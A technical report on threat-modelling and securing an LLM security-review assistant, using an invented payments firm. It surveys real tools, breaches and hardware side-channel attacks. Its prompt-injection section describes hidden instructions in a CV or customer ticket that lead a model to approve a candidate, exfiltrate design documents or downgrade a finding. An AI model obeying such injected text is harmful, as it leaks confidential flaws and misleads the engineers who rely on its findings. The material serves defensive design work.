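# Securing a language model that reads confidential design documents for security review

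## What a security-review assistant does and what it reads

A security-review assistant reads descriptions of computer systems and reports weaknesses that an attacker could use. Its core is a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write reports and operate other software. Companies add instructions, a search function and connections to their document stores. The term "review assistant" covers the model and these additions.

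JPMorgan Chase has built a review assistant for its banking systems, Dropbox has built one that works during code review, and Amazon's cloud business offers one to its customers. Their main appeal is saving time, since a manual security review can take weeks or months. But such an assistant can access the confidential plans of many systems, and it produces a list of unrepaired flaws, so the assistant itself needs protection.

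### Design documents, threat models and findings

A design document is a text or diagram that describes a system's components, the data that flows between them, its interfaces and its protections. Engineers often write it before they write any code. This report uses an invented payments company, Larkmoor, as its example throughout. One of Larkmoor's teams is planning a refund service that lets a shop return money to a customer's card. The design document contains a few pages of text and a diagram with four boxes: a web form for shop staff, a program that processes each request, a database of past payments, and a link to the bank. According to the text, only a manager may approve a refund above 500 euros.

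A reviewer uses the design document to make a threat model, which is a structured list of what could go wrong in the system and the planned countermeasures. *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models* (Elsharef, Zeng and Gu, 2024) lists the four questions behind threat modeling: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The paper also cites a study in which one threat model took 45 hours in the best case.

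Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the usual method for the second question. The reviewer draws the data flows and marks the trust boundaries, which are the lines between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Data that crosses such a line may need checking. The reviewer then goes through the diagram element by element with a checklist called STRIDE, whose letters stand for six kinds of threat:

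- spoofing, or claiming a false identity
- tampering, or changing data without permission
- repudiation, or denying an action that one took
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making a system unavailable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that one should not have

Microsoft warns that the checklist does not replace thinking like an attacker, and that a reviewer who only works down the list will miss some design flaws.

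A finding is a weakness that the review assistant or a human reviewer reports. A good finding describes the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, the steps and the consequences. A finding about the refund service might be that the web form checks whether the user is a manager but the program behind it does not, so a clerk who sends a request straight to the program can approve a refund of any size.

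### One document from upload to tracker

*Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes JPMorgan Chase's assistant of the same name in enough detail to show how it processes a document. The assistant works in two stages, each a chain of prompts, which are written instructions that the software sends to the model with the material accumulated so far. They contain the working knowledge of the bank's threat modellers, and the bank has published only simplified versions of the prompts.

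The first stage turns the upload, such as the refund team's diagram, into a description of the system. The first prompt asks for a broad account of the architecture, covering the components and how they relate, the points where data enters, the security boundaries, and the outside services the system depends on. The second prompt shortens that account. The third uses both versions to list the features that matter most for security, and the fourth uses everything so far to list the components that the threat model must cover. If the first account leaves out the link to the bank, the later steps will probably leave it out too. Users can read and correct the text between steps, so they have a chance to catch the omission.

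In the second stage, the user picks a role for the model, such as experienced threat modeller or cloud security analyst, and the model answers the matching prompt with a list of threat scenarios. Further prompts have the model sort each scenario by STRIDE category and by whether it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, and then propose mitigations. The whole process takes minutes and produces a table with one row per threat. Crossman and colleagues write the table as TM = [TS, f₁(TS), …, fₖ(TS)], where TS is the list of threat scenarios and each function f adds a column, such as the STRIDE category or the proposed countermeasure.

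Microsoft considers a threat model unfinished until the team has created work items for the findings and for the development and testing that will address them. Those items go into a tracker, a database of tasks with owners and priorities. At Larkmoor, the assistant files its findings directly in the tracker, each with a severity and a proposed fix, and the refund team picks them up.

Eight of the bank's experts volunteered to judge Auspex, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Each had already modelled the threats to one real banking system by hand, and now assessed what Auspex produced from that system's diagram. Auspex generated 246 threat scenarios, between 28 and 35 per system. The experts judged 142 of them (58%) realistic and marked 85 (35%) as false positives, meaning threats that do not exist or could not happen. Oddly, they marked 16 scenarios as both. The main outlier was a system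 that was a platform rather than a single application, which is not quite the kind of input Auspex is meant for. Most of the experts still thought that Auspex improved the work when a human expert used it.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4-Turbo, so the 35% is probably higher than a reviewer would see today. A more serious gap is that nobody counted the threats Auspex missed. The bank's experts each build threat models in their own way, so Crossman and colleagues did not use the manual models as an answer key. Missed threats arguably matter more than false alarms in a security review, because a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, while a missed threat can end up in the finished product.

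### How text reaches the model

Auspex works from what the user hands over. Other assistants fetch much of their material themselves, and most of the security problems start there.

The context is all the text that a model receives for one answer: the instructions, the question, the documents and any tool results. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training. The context usually begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Larkmoor's system prompt lists the company's security rules and specifies the format for findings.

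Larkmoor has 3,000 design documents, too many to send with every question, so the assistant uses retrieval, in which software searches the document store and places the matching passages in the context. For example, the system that Elsharef and colleagues built cut each document into 500-character pieces that overlapped by 20 characters. For each piece, it computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and stored it in a database. It also computed an embedding for each question, and the database returned the passages with the closest embeddings. A question about "approval limits" can therefore turn up a passage about managers and refunds that contains neither word.

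Tools are external functions the model can call, such as opening a web page or filing a finding. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context.

### What current assistants connect to

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, added threat modelling to its Security Agent as a preview in June 2026. According to AWS's *Create a threat model*, a user can supply design documents, source code or both. The agent can analyse a system that has no code yet from its documents alone. If the user supplies both, the documents set the scope and the code provides context about the existing system. Documents can be uploaded directly or come from Amazon's cloud storage or Confluence, a company wiki. The agent returns a description of the system and a list of threats, each with a severity, a STRIDE category and a recommendation. A related function,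 design security review, checks documents against the customer's own rules, such as which authorisation libraries engineers may use.

The agent reads architecture documents and existing threat models from the Confluence wiki, and AWS lets it create and update pages there with the results of its assessments. The customer chooses which pages the agent may use and what it may do with each.

Breitenbach and Mishra (2026), in *How Dropbox uses MCP and Dash to close the design-to-code security gap*, report that few engineers have the threat model in front of them by the time they check the code for a new feature. In 79 verified pairs of review and code change, the median delay between the two was about five weeks, and the longest was more than 11 months. Dropbox's assistant therefore searches for the relevant threat model whenever an engineer submits a code change, and compares the code with what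 the threat model requires. It does this through Dash, Dropbox's search product, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools.

To test the idea, the Dropbox team looked for the code that implemented all 150 security design reviews from the previous year and a half. Search by meaning linked 80% of the reviews to their code, but only 12% of those code changes mentioned the review. This is good evidence that such an assistant needs a search function, since explicit links would have missed most of the connections. The evidence on the quality of the findings is thinner, because Breitenbach and Mishra report that the assistant consistently found missing controls and contradictions with approved designs but give no rate of false or missed findings. Human reviewers make the final judgement, and the team intends most findings to be advice that doesn't block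 a code change.

A search function that can find an unlinked threat model can also find many other documents. Dropbox says that Dash's MCP connection lets a model search all the company content that the user has connected and read the documents it finds. Dropbox's *Connect and manage apps as an admin* lists Microsoft 365, Google Drive and Confluence among the possible sources, and users can include web results in their searches.

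### Prompt injection, exfiltration and manipulation

All this material arrives in one context, next to the operator's instructions. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The attack works because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. Defences can make it harder, but David C doubts that any will stop it completely.

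An attacker may want to exfiltrate data through a review assistant or to manipulate the assistant. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of the organisation. For example, a customer's ticket could get Larkmoor's assistant to open a page on an outside server and include part of the refund design in the request. That part of the design would then have left the company, even if every finding were still correct. Manipulation means changing what the assistant concludes or does by altering its inputs, instructions, training or software. For example, the ticket could get the assistant to rate the refund flaw as harmless, so that the flaw stays in the product even though no data has left the company. Prompt injection can serve either purpose, but an attacker can also achieve both without it, for instance with a stolen employee account or a tampered model.

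### The example in full

Eight of Larkmoor's 600 engineers form the security team, and only they may instruct the assistant. The assistant searches the design documents and opens web pages to look up documentation for outside software. It also reads tickets, because customers sometimes describe behaviour that points to a design flaw. It reads the tracker to avoid filing the same weakness twice.

Text is untrusted if someone not authorised to instruct the assistant could have written or changed it. By this definition, most of what Larkmoor's assistant reads is untrusted, including the company's own design documents.

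| Store or connection | What it holds | What the assistant can do | Who can write to it | Untrusted text? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Read | Security team | No |
| Reviewers' questions | Requests for a review | Read | Security team | No, unless a reviewer pastes in text from elsewhere |
| Design document store | 3,000 documents | Search, read | All 600 engineers; suppliers, through attachments | Yes |
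| Search index | Passages from the documents, with their embeddings | Search | Indexing software, which copies from the store | Yes |
| Customer tickets | Complaints and questions | Read | Any customer | Yes |
| Web | Public pages | Open | Anyone | Yes |
| Findings tracker | 400 unfixed weaknesses, with comments and proposed fixes | Read, write | Security team, engineers who make the repairs, the assistant | Yes |

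Each request also sends the full context to wherever the model runs. Larkmoor has not yet decided whether to run the model on its own hardware or have another company, called a provider, run it.

The tracker can contain untrusted text even though it is an internal record. Engineers outside the security team comment on its entries, and the assistant's own findings can repeat wording from a ticket or a web page. The assistant then reads that wording again in a later review.

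## Why the assistant is a high-value target

Larkmoor's assistant is worth attacking because it can search documents that used to be scattered, keeps a list of unfixed weaknesses, has permissions that most attackers lack, and produces reports that people act on. Attackers have been stealing engineering documents and lists of unfixed flaws for years, but there is much less evidence that they falsify what an AI assistant tells people.

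### Scattered documents in one place

An engineer on Larkmoor's refund team knows the refund service well and the company's other systems only vaguely. A thief needs broader knowledge, such as which systems trust the refund service and where the card numbers are. That information is scattered across the 3,000 design documents, and the assistant can put it together for anyone who can question it.

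The clearest sign that attackers want such material comes from F5, a US company whose BIG-IP products direct and protect traffic to other organisations' applications. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the US securities regulator dated 15 October, describes a state-backed intruder with "long-term, persistent access" to the environment where F5 develops BIG-IP and to its engineering knowledge management platform. The intruder took files that included parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws F5 was still working on. Some files from the knowledge platform contained configuration or implementation details for a small percentage of customers. A week later, in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), the company's security chief described the customer data as mainly internal notes, which can cover troubleshooting and requests for bug fixes.

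F5 learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025, but the filing does not say when it began. According to Insurance Journal (2025), people whom F5 had briefed said the break-in happened in late 2023, so the access probably lasted more than a year and a half. One of them said the intruders were then almost inactive for over a year, a tactic for waiting until activity logs are deleted, which many companies do after about twelve months.

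F5 also said it had no evidence that the intruders had accessed its customer-relationship, financial or support-case systems, or that they had modified its source code or its software build and release process. Outside security firms reviewed the claim about modification. If the intruders did wait until the relevant logs had expired, though, the lack of evidence of access is less reassuring.

The breach of F5's knowledge platform shows what a capable attacker was after, but it isn't evidence about attacks on AI, because the platform was an ordinary document store. The breach also supports the objection that the assistant wouldn't make things worse if Larkmoor's design documents were already in a wiki that an intruder could search.

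The objection is partly right, because an intruder can apparently pick out useful documents with plain keyword search. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) describes an intruder in the internal wiki and ticket tracker of Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure. The intruder searched for terms such as "remote access" and "token", then opened 202 of the 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of more than two million tickets. Cloudflare concluded from these choices that the intruder wanted to learn about the architecture and security of its global network.

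An assistant mostly adds speed for someone who can already read the wiki. It can search by meaning, so an intruder doesn't have to guess keywords. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) warns that an intruder with stolen credentials can ask an internal assistant for administrators' manuals or network maps. In one case the company investigated, an insider used the employer's own assistant to research internal systems, write an attack script and troubleshoot its errors.

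However, attackers increasingly bring their own AI, which makes the victim's assistant less valuable to them. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 investigation team, describes an attacker whose agents mapped a company's internal architecture and searched its code repositories during an intrusion that took less than 10 hours. An intruder like that could read 3,000 design documents without using Larkmoor.

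The concentration argument is much stronger for people who can't open the wiki at all. A customer can't search Larkmoor's design documents, but the assistant can, and it reads the customer's tickets.

### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet

An attacker who obtains a design document still has to work out what is wrong with the system, whereas a security review finding describes the flaw and often the steps to exploit it.

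An attacker got such a list from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, by logging in to its bug tracker with the password of a privileged user, who had apparently reused it on another site. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), the attacker read 185 non-public entries, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those in the released browser. Of the other ten, two stayed open for less than a week after the attacker read them, five for between 7 and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla knows of one that was used to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site.

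The attacker exploited only one of the 53 flaws, but most of them were already useless when the attacker found them. Larkmoor's tracker is a worse case because all 400 of its entries are unfixed. Design findings can also stay useful to an attacker for longer than ordinary bugs. Code often comes weeks after its design review, as it did at Dropbox, so a thief could learn of the flaw in Larkmoor's refund service before the service exists and wait for the launch.

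Microsoft reportedly had a breach similar to Mozilla's. In *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (Menn, 2017), five former employees said that a highly sophisticated group had broken into the company's internal database of unfixed vulnerabilities. Microsoft declined to discuss it.

It is less clear whether the F5 thieves used what they took. In October 2025, F5 knew of no exploitation of the flaws described in the stolen files. On the day it disclosed the breach, it published an advisory about a BIG-IP flaw that it thought could only disrupt service. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that F5 reclassified the flaw in March 2026 because it let attackers run their own code on the device, which they were by then doing. F5's October patch blocks the attack. Help Net Security reports no link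 between these attacks and the stolen files, so the timing is suggestive at most.

Someone who reads Larkmoor's tracker gets a list of weaknesses without probing a single system. Stolen findings are less valuable because some are wrong, as JPMorgan Chase's experts found with Auspex, and a thief would have to sort through those too. AI can also produce new findings cheaply. The attacker in the Unit 42 case had an agent leave the victim an 80-page technical audit with dozens of weaknesses that it had exploited. But the agent had to break into systems to write that audit, and Unit 42 lists recognisable traces that such agents leave.

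### Permissions that the attacker lacks

The assistant's account can open the document store and write to the tracker. A customer who gets the assistant to follow instructions in a ticket can use those rights. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into misusing its rights.

An attacker can also steal the account itself. The intruder at Cloudflare got in with one access token and three service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person. The credentials had leaked in an earlier breach at Okta, a login provider, and Cloudflare had failed to replace them because it believed they were unused. One of the accounts had administrator rights over the ticket tracker, and the intruder used it to create a normal-looking employee account as a way back in.

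In a similar case investigated by Palo Alto Networks, attackers compromised a sales-software supplier and used its valid tokens to enter a customer's Salesforce database. The traffic looked like routine automation. The customer then found nearly 100 other connections to the same database, many dormant or belonging to people who had left.

Some malware already looks for AI tools to use on the machines it infects. Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that checks for AI command-line tools and, if it finds one, runs ready-made prompts to search for configuration files. Because QUIETVAULT is already on the machine by then, the AI tool helps the attacker search more than it helps them get in.

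This reason matters more when the assistant has many more rights than the attacker. An intruder who has taken over a security reviewer's account gains little from the assistant's rights, but for a ticket author the gap is about as wide as it could be. Larkmoor can narrow the gap by giving the assistant fewer rights, but it can't make its documents less valuable.

### Conclusions that people act on

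Larkmoor's refund team repairs the problems listed in the tracker. Someone might question a downgraded finding because it still has an entry there, but a suppressed finding has no entry to question. Human review helps more with false alarms than with omissions, since a reviewer has to redo part of the work to notice what is missing.

An attacker can exploit a hidden flaw only if they know or guess that it exists. This favours employees and suppliers, who know the design. An outsider could still try to suppress findings in bulk and look for the flaws later, but might not find any.

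None of the thefts described so far involved a falsified conclusion. The closest thing to evidence of falsification is an intrusion in which someone could have falsified a great many conclusions.

### The intrusion into McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli, the internal AI assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey, works much like Larkmoor's assistant, though it doesn't do security reviews. McKinsey's technology chief at the time told The Stack in 2025 that the firm had converted all its knowledge into embeddings for retrieval.

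On 28 February 2026, a security startup called CodeWall aimed its autonomous hacking agent at Lilli. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the way in. Public documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepted requests, and 22 of them required no login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. The software handled the content of each search safely, but it copied the names of the data fields straight into the database command, so whoever chose the names could change the command. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest types of web flaw. After fifteen attempts, guided by error messages, the agent started to receive live data. CodeWall reported that it could reach:

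- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text
- 728,000 files
- 3.68 million document passages, the knowledge base that Lilli searched
- 95 system prompt and model configurations

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and the flaw allowed writing as well as reading. CodeWall says a single command could have changed the prompts.

McKinsey closed the open endpoints on 2 March, a day after CodeWall alerted it. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes an unnamed person close to McKinsey, who said that the files were stored separately and were "never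 at risk". According to the newspaper, CodeWall had a list of file names rather than the files themselves.

CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different things. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a sceptical commentary, separates what an attacker could have reached, what the agent actually opened, and what left the company. CodeWall's figures describe what could have been reached. They may count database rows rather than records the agent retrieved, and CodeWall published no proof that would settle this. McKinsey's statement covers only access to client data, so it doesn't rule out that the agent read employees' messages or the firm's own research. The agent did open something, since CodeWall describes the moment the first real employee identifier appeared. Nobody has shown that a large volume of data left McKinsey.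 CodeWall also sells this kind of testing, so it has a reason to make the numbers sound dramatic.

Storing the files separately from the search index would protect them less than it seems to. If the 3.68 million passages in Larkmoor's index were readable, someone who stole the index could probably read much of the files' content without the document store.

An attacker could have rewritten the writable prompts without using prompt injection or changing the software. This could have changed the answers for tens of thousands of consultants at once and led them to act on false conclusions. CodeWall doesn't report altering a prompt. Its claim that such a change "leaves no log trail" is too strong, as *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* points out, because a database can record changes if its owner sets it up to.

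Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that these were "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system," using the short form of application security. He is right about the cause, since a login requirement on 22 endpoints would have kept CodeWall's agent away from this flaw. A company that worries about its assistant should therefore first secure the web application around it, as it would any other. But the flaw exposed more in Lilli than the expense records it would have exposed in an expenses system. It gave access to the firm's documents, its employees' questions about them, and the instructions that shaped the answers. Those instructions were also writable, which Rai called a way to poison trust.

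### Assets and attackers at Larkmoor

Lilli's database held past conversations and configuration, assets that a list of document stores would miss. The following inventory for Larkmoor includes both, along with the assistant's own credentials.

| Asset | Why steal it | Why change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design documents and search index | Shows how the company's systems fit together | To make an unsafe design look safe |
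| Findings tracker | Gives 400 unfixed weaknesses | To close or downgrade a finding |
| Past questions and answers | Shows what the security team is worried about, with quoted passages | Little gain, except to hide an attack |
| System prompt | Shows which rules the assistant applies | To alter every later review |
| The assistant's credentials | Opens every store that the assistant can open | To keep access or widen it |

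The attackers differ in how much of this they can access. The table below ranks them for Larkmoor, from most to least pressing. The ranking is a judgement of both likelihood and damage, and another company could reasonably order them differently.

| Attacker | Can read directly | Can write | Could gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder with a security reviewer's account | Documents, tracker, the assistant's answers | Questions, findings, the system prompt | Nearly everything in the inventory |
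| Outside author of a ticket | Their own tickets | Tickets | Documents or findings that the assistant sends out; a downgraded finding |
| Employee outside the security team | Design documents open to them; findings they repair | Design documents, tracker comments | Other teams' findings; an easy review for their own project |
| Supplier | What Larkmoor shares with it | Attachments to design documents | Plans of the systems around its product; a favourable review |
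| Insider at the provider | The context of every request | Possibly the model or its answers | A steady supply of designs and findings |

The intruder comes first because break-ins are common and breaking into the assistant offers an attacker the most. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Where Mandiant could identify how the attacker got in, 32% of cases began with a software exploit, compared with 6% with a malicious insider and 5% with a compromised third party. These figures cover intrusions of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to who would attack a review assistant.

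The ticket author ranks second based more on reasoning than on known cases. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and its list of entry routes has no category for prompt injection. But any customer can write a ticket for free and without breaking in, and no other attacker gains as much access relative to what they started with. The attack works only if the assistant follows instructions in the ticket and can send data out or change a finding. If Larkmoor removed the assistant's access to tickets, this attacker would drop to the bottom of the table.

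Employees already have considerable access and a job to lose. Most would have a milder motive than theft, such as getting a project through review before a deadline. But some employees are not who they claim to be. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers, and criminals had also bribed staff or contractors for their passwords. A supplier can write to fewer documents than an employee can, but anyone who breaks into even an honest supplier can use its access, as happened with the stolen sales-software tokens.

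An insider at the provider ranks last because few people are in a position to attack this way, none of the incidents above involved such an insider, and the risk exists only if Larkmoor lets another company run the model. This attacker would rank near the top on damage alone, because the context of each request contains the most important passages and findings.

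## Choosing where the model runs and who can see the documents

Larkmoor can send its design documents to a provider or run a downloadable model itself. A provider's model is stronger and takes less work to use, but the provider's machines must hold each request in readable form while the model processes it. For most of Larkmoor's documents, a provider's service that keeps no logs is a reasonable choice. The list of unfixed weaknesses and the designs of the most critical systems justify the expense of running a model in-house.

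### Four arrangements

With a provider's standard service, the customer sends requests over the internet and accepts the default terms. Some providers also sell a no-retention service, which deletes each request once the model has answered it. An organisation can also run a downloadable model itself, either on machines with graphics processors (GPUs) that it rents in its own cloud account or on machines that it buys and keeps off the internet.

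| Arrangement | Who can read a document in transit | Who can read it in memory | Who can read it in logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard service | The provider, and any company that handles its connections | The provider | The provider, often for 30 days |
| No-retention service | The same | The provider | Nobody, with some exceptions |
| Own cloud account | The organisation | The organisation, and the cloud company unless the hardware prevents it | The organisation, and possibly the cloud company that stores them |
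| Own isolated machines | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation |

Cloud companies also sell access to closed models through a customer's account. The cloud company then acts as the provider, and its retention terms apply.

Encryption in transit protects a document only until the request is decrypted, which may happen on systems run by a company other than the provider. For its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare's network to decrypt requests inside the chosen region. The organisation's own logs need protection in all four arrangements.

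### What a provider keeps

OpenAI publishes detailed terms for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. By default it doesn't train on what API customers send. It does keep abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if required by law or if needed to protect its services or other people. Some functions store more. If Larkmoor put its search index in OpenAI's hosted store, for example, the passages would stay there until Larkmoor deleted them.

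With OpenAI's approval, customers can use Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of abuse-monitoring logs and turns off the storage of responses. It covers ordinary requests and embeddings, but not stored files, hosted search indexes or fine-tuning. Larkmoor would therefore have to keep the index on its own systems and send only the passages each review needs.

Even then, some data remains after the request ends. To avoid repeating computation on the same text, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from the model on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Someone who obtained these results unencrypted could reconstruct the text. OpenAI also keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, so a person would see an architecture diagram flagged by mistake. Operators of outside tools connected to the model set their own retention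 rules.

A bigger problem is that a review assistant's normal work can look like an attack. OpenAI's classifiers might flag, for example, a finding that explains how a clerk could approve a refund of any size. OpenAI reserves the right, after giving written notice, to withdraw no-retention from a specific customer for specific models if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store the content its classifiers flag and have people read it.

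Business customers who want to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models, must accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic considers this essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

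OpenAI previewed a different solution in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated checks look for patterns across requests, either on infrastructure that the customer controls or in OpenAI storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. Channel Insider quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Larkmoor's reviewers could easily match that pattern in a morning of ordinary work.

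Retention can therefore differ between two models from the same provider, and Larkmoor should check the terms again whenever it changes models.

### The 2025 order to preserve OpenAI's logs

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered API outputs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days (Willison, 2025). A review assistant's outputs would be its security findings.

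Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that OpenAI objected, but a district judge refused on 26 June to reconsider the order. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to most ChatGPT subscriptions and to the standard API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, nor did it affect API customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had no stored data from them to preserve.

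The two sides then agreed to end the duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also continues to preserve logs from accounts linked to website domains the publishers named. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data, and that it has not given the data to the newspaper or the court.

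Nobody has reported a leak of the stored logs. But customers who had counted on deletion after 30 days had no say in the change, and some of their data still exists. This is the best practical argument for a no-retention service, because a court can't order a provider to preserve logs it never kept, though it could order the provider to start keeping them.

### How confidential computing works

No-retention terms cover what happens after a request. While the model is working, the text is in the machine's memory, where whoever administers the machine can usually read it. Confidential computing is a set of processor features meant to prevent this, even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine's software. It would let Larkmoor run a model in its cloud account without trusting the cloud company's administrators.

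The processor sets aside encrypted memory for Larkmoor's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with other customers' virtual machines. The encryption key stays inside the chip, which decrypts data only to work on it. The cloud company's software can start and stop the virtual machine, but it can read only encrypted bytes from the memory. Some GPUs have a similar feature, so the model can run on them too.

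Encrypted memory doesn't tell Larkmoor which program is running inside it. A dishonest host could start an altered version that copies every document out. Attestation is a proof of which software is running. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It then signs a report, which in simplified form is:

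report = Sign_K(H(software), n, P)

K is a signing key that the chip's maker vouches for, and H is the hash function. n is a random number that Larkmoor has just sent, so an attacker can't reuse an old report. P is a public key, and only the protected machine holds the matching private key.

The last step is to release the document key. Larkmoor encrypts its stored design documents and keeps the key on a separate server. That server checks the signature, the random number and the fingerprint. If all three are right, it encrypts the document key with P and sends it to the protected machine. Only that machine can decrypt the key, so the documents become readable only in its memory. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint no longer matches and the server doesn't send the key.

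The protection slows the model somewhat, mainly when data moves between the processor and the GPU. A review sends a fairly small amount of text and then keeps the GPU busy for a while, so the slowdown should be modest. Larkmoor can measure it by timing the same reviews with the protection on and off.

### TEE.fail and other attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, a physical attack on this kind of protection. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its DDR5 memory, a type used in recent servers, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

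The attack works because Intel and AMD use a deterministic encryption mode, as The Hacker News (2025) explains. Writing the same value to the same memory address twice produces the same encrypted bytes, so an attacker can gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents. The researchers used these patterns to extract attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attacker with a stolen K can sign a false report. Larkmoor's key server would accept the signature and send the document key to an unprotected computer. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also compromise Nvidia's GPU protection, because an attacker can run AI workloads outside it. Guards at the cloud company's data centre are only a partial defence, because the key can come from a machine other than the one Larkmoor rents. The attacker would still have to get Larkmoor's virtual machine or its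 requests onto the unprotected computer, which is much easier for a dishonest host than for an outsider.

The chip makers don't plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain out of scope despite the research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of its own protection and rules out mitigations. Neither company is breaking a promise, because both had already excluded physical attacks. But a customer that buys confidential computing because it distrusts the people in the data centre isn't getting the protection it wanted.

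Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud host exploits the way AMD server processors set up memory routing at start-up. The host can then read and change the protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. Another technique, TDXRay, doesn't break the encryption, but it lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel-protected machine uses. AMD's document on the technique, *TDXRay*, classes its methods as known behaviour outside the scope of AMD's protection.

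Confidential computing still stops an ordinary administrator from copying a machine's memory, and it makes an intruder's job harder. Larkmoor should use it if the slowdown is small, but not as a reason to give documents to a cloud company it wouldn't otherwise trust.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can't read the documents anywhere may still learn something by watching the connection. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services stream each token to the user as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the token but not its size, since the encrypted version is longer than the original by a small constant:

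size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

An internet provider, or anyone else on the network path, can therefore record the sizes and timing of the pieces.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an observer can recognise a conversation's topic from only the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They sent 28 hosted models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the replies, then projected the results to traffic with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an observer could identify a fifth of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

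The projection extrapolates from a much smaller test with one topic and single questions, so real traffic could be harder to classify. But McDonald and Bar Or think longer conversations and more training data could make it easier.

It would do little harm if an observer learned that Larkmoor's security team was asking about refunds. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack that is more worrying. It infers the length of each token from packet sizes, then uses a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences that fit those lengths. Larkmoor's replies contain findings, so even a rough reconstruction could reveal a flaw.

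McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually resistant to them. They scored the classifier on a scale where 100% is perfect:

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding random padding to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Mixing in fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

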